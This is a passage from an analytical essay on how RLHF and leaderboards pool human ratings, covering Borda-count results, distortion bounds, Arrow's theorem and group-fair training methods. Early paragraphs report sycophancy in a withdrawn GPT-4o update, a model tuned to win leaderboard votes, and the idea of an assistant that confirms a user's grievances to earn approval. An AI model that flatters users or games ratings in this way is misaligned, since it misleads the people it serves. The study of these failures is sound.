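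OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction goes in this direction, though it doesn't explain in its accounts how it would measure that satisfaction. Milli and colleagues describe another approach, by Agarwal and others, which uses the timing of users' return visits to estimate whether recommendations served their more reflective preferences. This makes sense in Kleinberg's model, where system 2 alone decides whether to open the app.

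But in the same model, a platform may learn little from a return visit about how much the user benefits. Users return in every row of the table of examples above, whether the benefit is 4.8 or 0, because they stay away only when they expect a visit to leave them worse off. The platform would need more information, such as how often users return or what they say when asked. People also return to things they wish they could give up.

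Leaderboards have also begun to use what happens after an answer. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, based on signals such as whether users download the files, try again or express disapproval. These signals need interpretation, just as votes do. One of them, steerability, originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. At the end of September Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge.

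Waiting also creates problems whichever signal the designer chooses. Most users won't answer a question about a conversation they had six months ago, and those who do may blame the advice for bad luck or credit it for good luck. The designer also has to choose how long to wait, and that choice can change the answer. A harsh review of a novel may look cruel after a day, useful after a year, and irrelevant after ten. The system may also have changed the person in the meantime. As in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, a system that aims to satisfy the user's final judgment can do well by changing that judgment. An assistant that has spent months confirming someone's grievances might get an excellent report from her at the end.

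### Who can challenge the correction?

The best argument for correcting ratings is that leaving them uncorrected is also a choice. OpenAI chose to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, decided how much weight to give them, and chose to collect them at the moment when flattery works best. If it had left the April update in place, its decisions would have shaped ChatGPT just as much. Raw votes on a leaderboard aren't neutral either, because developers can tune models to win them. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Refusing to correct for tone or formatting would favor whichever company tuned its models for them most aggressively.

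Like the cafeteria director, a company can't avoid choosing, in this case how much weight to give user feedback. But having to choose doesn't mean that the weight it prefers reflects what its users really want, or that it has the authority to decide for everyone.

Critics can fairly call some of these corrections paternalism without accountability. The people who tested the GPT-4o update liked it, but OpenAI employees decided that it fell short of the company's expectations, and OpenAI withdrew it for everyone. The company published no figures from the A/B test or from the feedback that led to the withdrawal, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was on either side. A company could also cite users' long-term interests to defend a change that mainly benefits itself.

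How serious this objection is depends largely on what users and outsiders can do about a correction. LMSYS released its votes and code and showed the adjusted ranking beside the original, so anyone who thinks lists are useful can remove the adjustment for them and see which models rank highest. Twitter let people switch from the algorithm's feed to the latest tweets. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions for how it should behave, and OpenAI said it wanted them to have more control. These controls answer much of the objection for users who simply prefer a warmer tone.

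Letting users choose an assistant's personality works less well when a correction protects people from harm. Someone in a mental health crisis who wants an assistant to confirm her fears may be the first to choose the most agreeable personality. OpenAI says one of its main lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A company can defend overruling such a user by saying that agreement may hurt her. It doesn't have to claim that her real self wants to hear something else, which is the claim Berlin warned against.

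Written standards, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, give outsiders something to hold a company to. OpenAI says it places significant weight on "people's welfare" and that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. But OpenAI had published the Model Spec before the April update, and its testers knew it well. The company still released the model, as it had no test for sycophancy and the numbers from users were favourable.

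## What does a model learn when many raters' judgments are pooled?

The people who rate an AI system's answers often want different things from it. A designer who fits one set of scores to all their votes settles these differences, even if unintentionally. To isolate this problem, researchers usually set aside the doubts raised so far and assume that each rater knows how good every answer is for her. They call this the answer's utility, and in this section a rater's "true preference" means this utility.

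### A grant that most users don't need

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not included in the reward model's input. The rater's identity is the most obvious case, since developers usually pool votes anonymously. The rater's instructions, the date and passing mistakes also count if they influence the vote.

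In one example, a company trains a chatbot on its customers' votes to help American students apply to college. One question is whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

Suppose that 80% of users are well off and each loses 0.1 from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 1.0. (The utilities are only an illustration.) Showing it changes average utility by

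$$0.8 \times (-0.1) + 0.2 \times 1.0 = +0.12$$

But if everyone votes for what they prefer, 80% vote against showing the grant information, and the Bradley–Terry gap in favour of hiding it is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if the grant were worth 100 to each low-income student. Training on this score spares most users a small annoyance but leaves those students without information they need to work out how to afford college.

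### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The fitted scores follow the majority when there are only two answers, and the Borda count when there are three or more. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3.1 that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks the answers exactly by Borda count, whatever the hidden context.

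The proof starts from the best fit. If no small change to A's score *r<sub>A</sub>* can improve the fit, then

$$\sum_{C} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_C)}} \;=\; \sum_{C} P(A \text{ preferred to } C)$$

where the sums run over all the answers, and A against itself counts as half a win on both sides. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if it meets every answer once. The right side is the number it gets in the data. If A gets more wins than B, the model must also predict more wins for A. It can do so only by giving A the higher score, since A and B face the same opponents and a higher score improves the odds against all of them.

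This version assumes unlimited votes, a model that can give each answer any score, and raters who compare every pair equally often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that doesn't need the last assumption. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank answers by their chance of beating an answer drawn from that distribution. The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

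A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it won't match the Borda count exactly. The theorem describes what the fitting procedure would produce with unlimited data and a large enough network.

### A third answer changes the winner

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row of the table gives the share of votes that an answer wins:

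| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If A and B were the only answers, A would win, because 60% of raters prefer it to B. With C included, B wins the Borda count by 1.4 to 1.2, because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of raters prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.3 higher than A, so it predicts that B would get 58% of the votes against A, when B actually gets 40%.

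Although C is nobody's favourite, whoever decides how often it appears also decides whether A or B wins. By the more general theorem, A wins if C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison, and B wins if it makes up more. C's share may be set unintentionally, because language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-duplicates can change the learned scores. If a model happened to paraphrase C several times, B could win without any rater changing her mind. Developers can merge exact copies, but it is harder to tell whether two similar answers are really the same.

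In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined how often this matters, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then calculated the Borda ranking for different ways of sampling the options. The ranking depended on the sampling for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of these the top option did too. The respondents hadn't compared options in pairs, so these figures depend on a model of how they would have voted. But the surveys weren't designed to produce such reversals, so the A, B, C example is probably not a rare exception.

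B isn't obviously the wrong winner, since no rater puts it last, whereas 40% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with stronger but narrower support. Critics say that this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues give the example of a population in which a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. The Borda count picks medium, although no one strongly wants it.

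Whether a compromise is worth having depends on how much people would gain from the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with nearly the same votes as in the table. In their case, 60% of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. In every pair, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average, so a designer who checked only the majorities would find nothing wrong. But B wins the Borda count, even though its average value is less than half of A's.

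### When pooling recovers the average

Pooling does sometimes rank answers by average utility, and Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives a sufficient condition. Each rater's utility for an answer can be written as the population's average for that answer plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition might roughly hold if the answers differ in general quality and people's tastes vary about equally over all of them.

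The Pell Grant example violates this condition, because users disagree sharply about one answer and hardly at all about the alternatives. Many contested topics probably violate it too.

No fitting method can remove the problem altogether. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the raters gain 3 from B and half lose 1, so B is worth 1 on average. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so B is worth −1 on average. The votes split evenly in both populations, so any method that always gives the same output for the same votes must rank A and B wrongly in one of them. This proves Theorem 3.4. The theorem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't reveal values, but here the raters make no mistakes, and the missing information is how strongly they feel. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to raters whose votes are noisy.

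This counts against the Borda count only if average utility is the right standard, which is also a value judgement. Averaging utilities requires a common scale on which a poor student's gain of 1.0 outweighs the small losses of four richer students, and votes can't establish such a scale. The Borda count doesn't need one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in her own ranking, so very strong feelings count for less. They think this is unfair to the students who need the grant, but also warn that giving extra influence to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

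### Scoring the disagreement as well as the answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning, a way to detect when hidden context matters. It predicts a range of scores that different raters, or the same rater under different instructions, might give an answer, whereas an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. One version predicts the scores' average and variance, and the other predicts the probability of each of ten score levels.

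They tested both in 2023 on small reward models built from Llama 2. For the training data they used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later adapted. The original prompts gave away which instruction the raters had followed, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite standard. They then took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

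| Reward model | Votes used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Identified the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (ten levels), by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (ten levels), by worst 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

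The distributional models did detect the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. In the version that predicts an average and a variance, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness alone and 77% after training on harmlessness alone, but only 53% after training on both.

The predicted range made the reward model safer only when the team judged each answer by the bottom of its range. When the team used the average instead, the ten-level model chose harmful answers more often than the standard one. So the improvement came from judging answers cautiously, which is sensible when a harmful answer does more damage than an unnecessary refusal. The same caution would probably backfire in the Pell Grant case. Users disagree about the grant information, so its range is wide, and judging it by the bottom of that range would give the designer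 another reason to hide it.

### How much can be lost?

So far, we have assumed that raters always vote for the answer they prefer. Real votes are noisier. Someone who barely prefers one answer will often vote for the other, while someone with a strong preference rarely will, so this noise gives the pooled votes some information about how strongly raters feel.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far this information can go. In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she follows her own Bradley–Terry formula:

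$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_A-u_B)}}$$

A higher β means that votes follow utilities more reliably. (It is unrelated to the penalty that had the same symbol in the account of InstructGPT.) To fit the Pell Grant example into this model, let hiding the information be worth 0.1 to well-off users and nothing to low-income ones, and let showing it be worth nothing to the well-off and 1 to the others. The shares of votes for showing it are then:

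| β | Well-off users | Low-income users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 99.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 100.0% | 41.5% |

At β = 1, the vote favors the option with higher average utility. Well-off users vote almost at random because they don't care much, so the low-income students decide the result. At β = 10, most well-off users vote for the option they slightly prefer, and they win because they outnumber the students.

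At β = 5 the votes are almost exactly tied. Low-income students care ten times as much as well-off users, but their vote share is only about four times as far from 50% (49 points versus 12), and there are four times as many well-off users. If the tie were exact and the grant answer were compared with 99 others, each with the same utilities as hiding the information, every pair of answers would split the votes evenly. No method could then pick out the grant answer from the votes except by luck, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08.

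The ratio of these two numbers, 2.5, is close to the worst that can happen to a good method at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in whichever population makes this ratio largest. They prove, with a construction much like the one above, that if each user casts one vote and there are many answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

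$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited users. This comes to about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. The formula compares two rates at which utility affects votes. Near a tie at β = 5, each unit of utility is worth 1.25 in vote share, but the full step from 0 to 1 adds only 0.49. Dividing the larger number by the smaller gives 2.53, which is how far many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones.

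Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic β by supposing that a user picks her least favourite answer over her favourite 1% of the time. That gives a β of about 4.6 and an unavoidable distortion of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. A distortion of about this size means that in some possible population, the average user gets about 40% of what she could have had. It doesn't mean that users of any actual assistant lose the other 60%, since few populations will be so finely balanced.

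### Choosing answers that no rival can beat

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this lower limit. It drops the scores and treats the choice of answers as a game between two players. Each player picks an answer, or a random mixture of answers, and tries to win as many of the raters' votes as possible against the other. The method trains the assistant to follow an equilibrium strategy, which on average gets at least half the votes against any rival. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

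In the A, B, C example, Nash learning picks A because it beats both B and C, regardless of how often C appears. The method needs a mixture only if the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

In Nash learning's game, the equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least half the votes, even against the policy with the highest average utility. Weak preferences may contribute to that result, but they can outweigh strong ones only by the ratio of rates given above. Nash learning can still fail the low-income students. If votes are reliable and the only choice is whether to show the grant information, it chooses what the well-off majority prefers, as RLHF does.

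RLHF has worse guarantees. Without a penalty for drifting from the model it started from, the assistant's distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable distortion (a bound of about 6.4 at β = 5), and for large β it is at least about twice the unavoidable distortion. But RLHF normally includes such a penalty, and Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Their proof uses a population like this one, with β = 5:

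| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

In direct comparisons, 71% of votes favour A over B. Both do badly against C, but B does slightly better, with 3.6% of the votes to A's 3.2%, because the small minority nearly always votes for B. Suppose C appears in the data 150 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how they fare against C, so B scores higher than A. C scores highest of all, so the order of A and B matters only if the assistant can't give C. That can happen if the original model almost never produced C and the limit on drift keeps the assistant from learning to. The assistant then gives B, which is worth less than a sixth as much as A to the average user.

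Nash learning avoids this problem because it uses the direct comparison between A and B. With the limit in place, the same guarantee holds relative to the best policy the limit allows.

The example requires a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly RLHF can do when the two match. A match is probably closer to normal practice, since developers often have raters compare the model's own answers.

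If developers choose pairs so that some answers are mostly compared with particular other answers, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues find this worrying for Chatbot Arena, which fits the same Bradley–Terry model and shows new and highly ranked AI models more often than others. The top-ranked AI model could in principle serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one, though the researchers don't claim to have found such a case.

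### Finding out more about the raters

These limits apply to anonymous votes, so a designer can do better by recording who cast them. Shirali and colleagues consider how much each kind of record would help. If the designer knows only that the same person cast two particular votes, she can estimate how much the strength of raters' preferences varies and use this to approximately correct the standard fit.

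If someone from every type of rater votes on every pair, the designer can recover the average exactly, by a surprising route. She keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds of choosing A over B are *e* raised to her utility gap, and the odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are the product of these:

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = e^{\,g_1}\cdot e^{\,g_2}\cdots e^{\,g_n} = e^{\,g_1+g_2+\cdots+g_n}$$

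where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gap for type *i*. Take a panel of four well-off users, each with a gap of −0.1 for showing the grant information, and one low-income user with a gap of 1.0. The sum is 0.6, so unanimous votes for showing it outnumber unanimous votes against it by *e*<sup>0.6</sup>, or 1.82 to 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by five gives 0.12, the correct average.

But the panel agrees only about 6% of the time, so the designer discards the other 94% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly from the votes and is guaranteed to reach the right answer must discard data in this way. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more compute.

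Researchers tested the unanimous method on simulated users, split equally among those who liked long, medium and short answers. A standard reward model correctly ranked 89.6% of test pairs by average utility, and the unanimous method raised this to 93.9%. The comparison favors the unanimous method because the researchers redrew the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, whereas real raters would have to vote on the same pair repeatedly.

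*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that standard fitting tends to give less weight to raters whose preferences are strong, since their votes hardly vary. A standard reward model is fitted to match the share of votes on each pair, so a 90–10 split affects it differently from a 60–40 split. With the paper's sign estimator, which needs no information about individual raters, the model is fitted only to predict as many votes correctly as possible.

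This recovers the average ranking if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Economists often assume this symmetry. The Pell Grant example violates it, because a few users are far above the average and many are slightly below it. If the votes are reliable, the sign estimator hides the information too.

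To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions, and estimate how likely each was to prefer one answer to another. A standard reward model disagreed with the group's average utility on about 12–13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. Disagreement within the group wasn't perfectly symmetric, so the sign estimator doesn't seem to need exact symmetry. But two simulated people typically differed by only ten percentage points in how likely they were to prefer an answer. Using a single language model to play all 200 may well make them more alike than the real people are, and the sign estimator's advantage grew when the team artificially increased their differences.

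### Giving different people different answers

All these methods are ways to find a single policy for everyone. An assistant with some data about its users can do better. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information to everyone raises average utility by 0.12, but showing it only to low-income students raises it by 0.2 without annoying anyone.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. The designer lists groups of users in advance, and the assistant can see which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap. From one vote per user, the method learns a policy that meets Gölz and colleagues' limit in every group at once. Nash learning meets it only for the population as a whole, so a small group can do much worse. For a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, the loss almost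 disappears as the number of votes grows.

Brodkey and colleagues also measured the loss using real people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated vote per person, then used held-back ratings to calculate how satisfied each group would be. With Nash learning, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so the best single policy for that group would have given it about 28% more utility. With the new method, it was 1.08.

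Both are well below a worst case like 2.53, which suggests that ordinary disagreements about taste cause much smaller losses than the theorems allow. But coffee is an easy test because there were only four options and the stakes were low. The calculation also treats ratings as measures of utility, although people use rating scales differently and, like some PRISM users, sometimes inconsistently.

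The guarantee covers only the groups the designer thought to list. A company that groups its users by age and country but never asks about family income may serve each group well and still hide the grant from the students who need it.

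## Is any way of combining raters neutral between them?

A designer who would rather not take sides between raters might look for a rule of combination that favours none of them. Voting theorists have compared such rules since the eighteenth century, and they disagree about which is best. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much can depend on the choice. In their example, 23 voters rank three options:

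| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here: most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins. The same ballots therefore produce a different winner under each of the three rules.

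In this section, a rater's true preference is again her utility for each answer, or just her ranking where a rule uses nothing more.

### What Arrow proved

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) why theorists can't simply find a better rule. Take a finite number of people and at least three options. Arrow set four conditions for a rule that turns the people's rankings into a group ranking:

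| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have |
| Collective rationality | The group ranking is complete and never runs in a circle |
| Unanimity | If everyone ranks *x* above *y*, so does the group |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person orders those two |

He proved that only dictatorships satisfy all four. There is then one person *d* for whom

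$$x \succ_d y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ y \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

whatever everyone else prefers. With only two options, majority vote satisfies every condition without a dictator, so the theorem needs the third option.

A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is complete and has no cycles. It also has to handle any preferences the raters have. Standard reward learning avoids dictatorship by violating independence. In the earlier example where raters compared A, B and C, whether A beat B depended on how often C appeared. Conitzer and colleagues regard some weakening of independence as generally necessary to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

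Combining raters' preferences is easier on some subjects than the theorem suggests. If raters disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal length, head-to-head majorities can't form a cycle, so majority vote works well. But a designer can't count on raters disagreeing in such an orderly way about politics or religion.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, but Amartya Sen proved in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that asking people how strongly they feel doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. Suppose one rater scores *x* and *y* at 90 and 20, and another scores them at 55 and 50. If nobody knows how a point on one rater's scale compares with a point on the other's, we can stretch and shift each scale separately until both pairs of scores become 1 and 0. Under independence, the group's choice between *x* and *y* can use only these two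 scores from each person. After rescaling, the scores show only which option each person prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies as before.

If raters share a common scale, so that a point means the same for everyone, ranking options by their average score satisfies the other conditions and has no dictator. But neither scores nor votes can establish such a scale. A developer who averages ratings out of 100 assumes that a rater who stays between 40 and 60 cares less than one who uses the whole range, but that rater may just be scoring cautiously.

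### When everyone prefers the answer that scores lower

A Bradley–Terry model that can give every answer any score respects unanimous preferences, because its ranking follows the Borda count. But a real reward model calculates its scores from an answer's features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can then fail to respect unanimous preferences, even though unanimity seems the easiest condition to meet. It can also go against the majority on some pairs when a different weighted sum would match the majority on all of them. Any method that minimises a similar convex penalty for disagreeing with raters can fail in both ways too.

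We can see why by adding labels to the three answers at the core of their proof:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two of three raters value detail and accuracy equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The third wants only brevity, so she ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits the raters two to one, and each split alone would give a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The gaps can't all be 0.69, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best compromise puts A about 0.47 above B, and B about 0.47 above C. But A differs from B only in detail, so detail must account for that entire gap. Detail then also accounts for all of B's lead over C, and accuracy gets a weight of zero.

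Now take a new answer, D, with 0.1 less detail than C and 0.2 more accuracy. Two raters in three prefer D because it is better on balance, and the third prefers it because it is shorter. The reward model scores it below C. Ge and colleagues prove that this can also happen when the training data include everyone's votes for the better answer. (Their published proof contains a wrong value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that it can be corrected.)

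A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. The model has limited freedom to fit the comparisons, and common comparisons and those between very different answers influence the fit most. It can therefore rank two similar answers in the opposite order from the one every rater prefers. If the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly over all directions in the feature space, weighted sums satisfy unanimity again under suitable assumptions, though they can still go against a majority.

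Large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously, so these failures may have little practical effect on them. Hollender and Kraiczy think the failures matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats in majority votes. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the answer with the highest Copeland score that a weighted sum can put in that place. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. This restriction is necessary because, as they prove, no rule using only the direction of each majority always respects unanimous preferences in this setting.

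Ge and colleagues' rule passes both tests. It also ranks an answer first if most raters do, and a winning answer never loses first place because a rater has come to like it more. But they offer the rule as theory, not as a better way to train assistants. It requires the majority preference on every pair and all the unanimous preferences, whereas developers usually have only a few comparisons from each rater.

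The rule also assumes that a weighted sum of the features could reproduce each rater's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by allowing a separate correction to each answer's score, and measure how large the corrections must be to satisfy the conditions. The corrections don't carry over to new answers, so the practical method also penalises the weighted sum for comparisons it gets wrong. On one dataset of real preferences, this method still broke the two conditions, though about 16% less often than Bradley–Terry fitting did.

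### Four rules and a hedge

Even a rule that passes such tests favours some raters over others. Suppose users ask an assistant for help with a neighbour whose hedge blocks their light. It can suggest a chat over the fence, write a firm letter, or write a letter that threatens to sue. Three groups of users value these answers differently, on a scale that we assume means the same for everyone:

| Users | Chat | Firm letter | Threat |
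|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, who want the matter settled | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 30%, who have lost patience | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 10%, tenants who fear trouble | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The four approaches recommend the following:

| Rule | Answer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Threat | 6.6 |
| Majority support | Firm letter | 6.0 |
| Best for the worst-off group | Chat | 4.0 |
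| Separate model for each group | Each group's favourite | 7.6 |

The threat has the highest average because the impatient users gain so much from it. Someone who favours averaging thinks strong wishes should count for more than weak ones. Majority rule gives each person an equal vote however much she cares, and it picks the firm letter, which beats the threat by 70% to 30% and the chat by 90% to 10%. The Borda count also picks the firm letter.

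The worst-off rule uses only the lowest number for each answer, which is 4 for the chat, 3 for the firm letter and 0 for the threat. The tenants decide the result here, and would even if they made up only one in a thousand users.

Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is one compromise between these rules. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A designer can't apply such a rule if each rater makes only one comparison, because the votes don't show how strongly anyone feels. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under some conditions, and the time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how much she cares.

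Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a training method on the worst-off rule. Raters don't arrive sorted into groups, so the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her votes. It then refits each model to its own raters, and repeats these steps until the groups settle. After that, it trains the assistant to maximise

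$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]$$

where *r<sub>u</sub>* is the reward model for group *u*, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. In practice, each training step improves the assistant for whichever group is doing worst.

In one test with two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also compared trained assistants with the original model. The assistant trained for the worst-off group won 57.8% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 55.6% by the minority's. An assistant trained on a single reward model, from data with a ten-to-one imbalance, won 56.0% and 45.0%. Training for the worst-off group therefore helped the minority considerably,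 apparently without hurting the majority. But GPT-4 played the raters and also judged the answers, on only 50 prompts, so these results are weak evidence of how real groups would fare.

The method also depends on identifying which group is worst off, which can't be determined from votes. If we added 5 to every score in one group's reward model, the model would fit the votes just as well, but the group would look much better off, and the method might never train the assistant for that group's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' rewards as though they shared a scale, an assumption that averaging also requires.

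### What a separate model leaves open

In the hedge example, giving each group its favourite answer produces the highest average and overrules nobody. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to approximate this. Each user casts too few votes to train her own reward model, so developers describe her with a few numbers and adapt a shared model to those numbers. An assistant can also show several answers side by side, or vary its answers at random so that each view appears some of the time.

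But the neighbours didn't rate anything. Suppose a threat costs the neighbour 8, a firm letter costs him 1, and a chat costs him nothing. A firm letter for everyone is then worth 6.0 − 1 = 5.0 on average. Personalised answers are worth

$$7.6 - (0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 8) = 4.6$$

so they now do worse than the majority's choice. Adding more detail about each user's preferences wouldn't reveal this, because the loss falls on someone who isn't a user. The same goes for answers that help a user write propaganda, cheat a customer or monitor a partner's phone.

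Conitzer and colleagues give further reasons to be cautious about building a separate AI system for each group. A group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, but the US federal government may need one system for decisions that affect all its citizens. These separate systems may also have to interact, and could conflict if their goals differ.

Someone also has to decide what users may personalise. Few people would object to a user choosing a warmer tone, but more would object if a user wanted the assistant to confirm that vaccines are poison. Halpern and colleagues point to worries that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and some researchers therefore want to limit it. But users will disagree about the limits too, and letting each user set her own would defeat their purpose, so the designer again needs one rule for everybody.

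### Who votes, and on which wishes

Much of the result depends on who does the rating, which is settled before any rule applies. If tenants never take rating jobs, the table loses its last group, and the lowest remaining values are 4 for the chat, 5 for the firm letter and 6 for the threat. The worst-off rule then picks the threat, which is the worst answer for tenants, the group the rule was meant to protect.

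Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone the system will affect. Since a developer can't ask them all, it could choose a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint others to rate for them. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues also question whether every rater should count equally. Elections count votes equally, but a developer might reasonably give more weight to a doctor's ratings of medical answers. OpenAI went further with InstructGPT, screening raters partly for agreement with its own researchers.

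Designers may also want to ignore some of a rater's wishes while counting the rest. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences from social welfare. He argued that utilitarians count people's wishes out of goodwill towards them as members of one moral community, and that this goodwill can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. Suppose 6 of the 10 points the impatient users give the threat come from the pleasure of frightening the neighbour. Without those points, the threat's average falls from 6.6 to 4.8, and the firm letter wins on average utility too.

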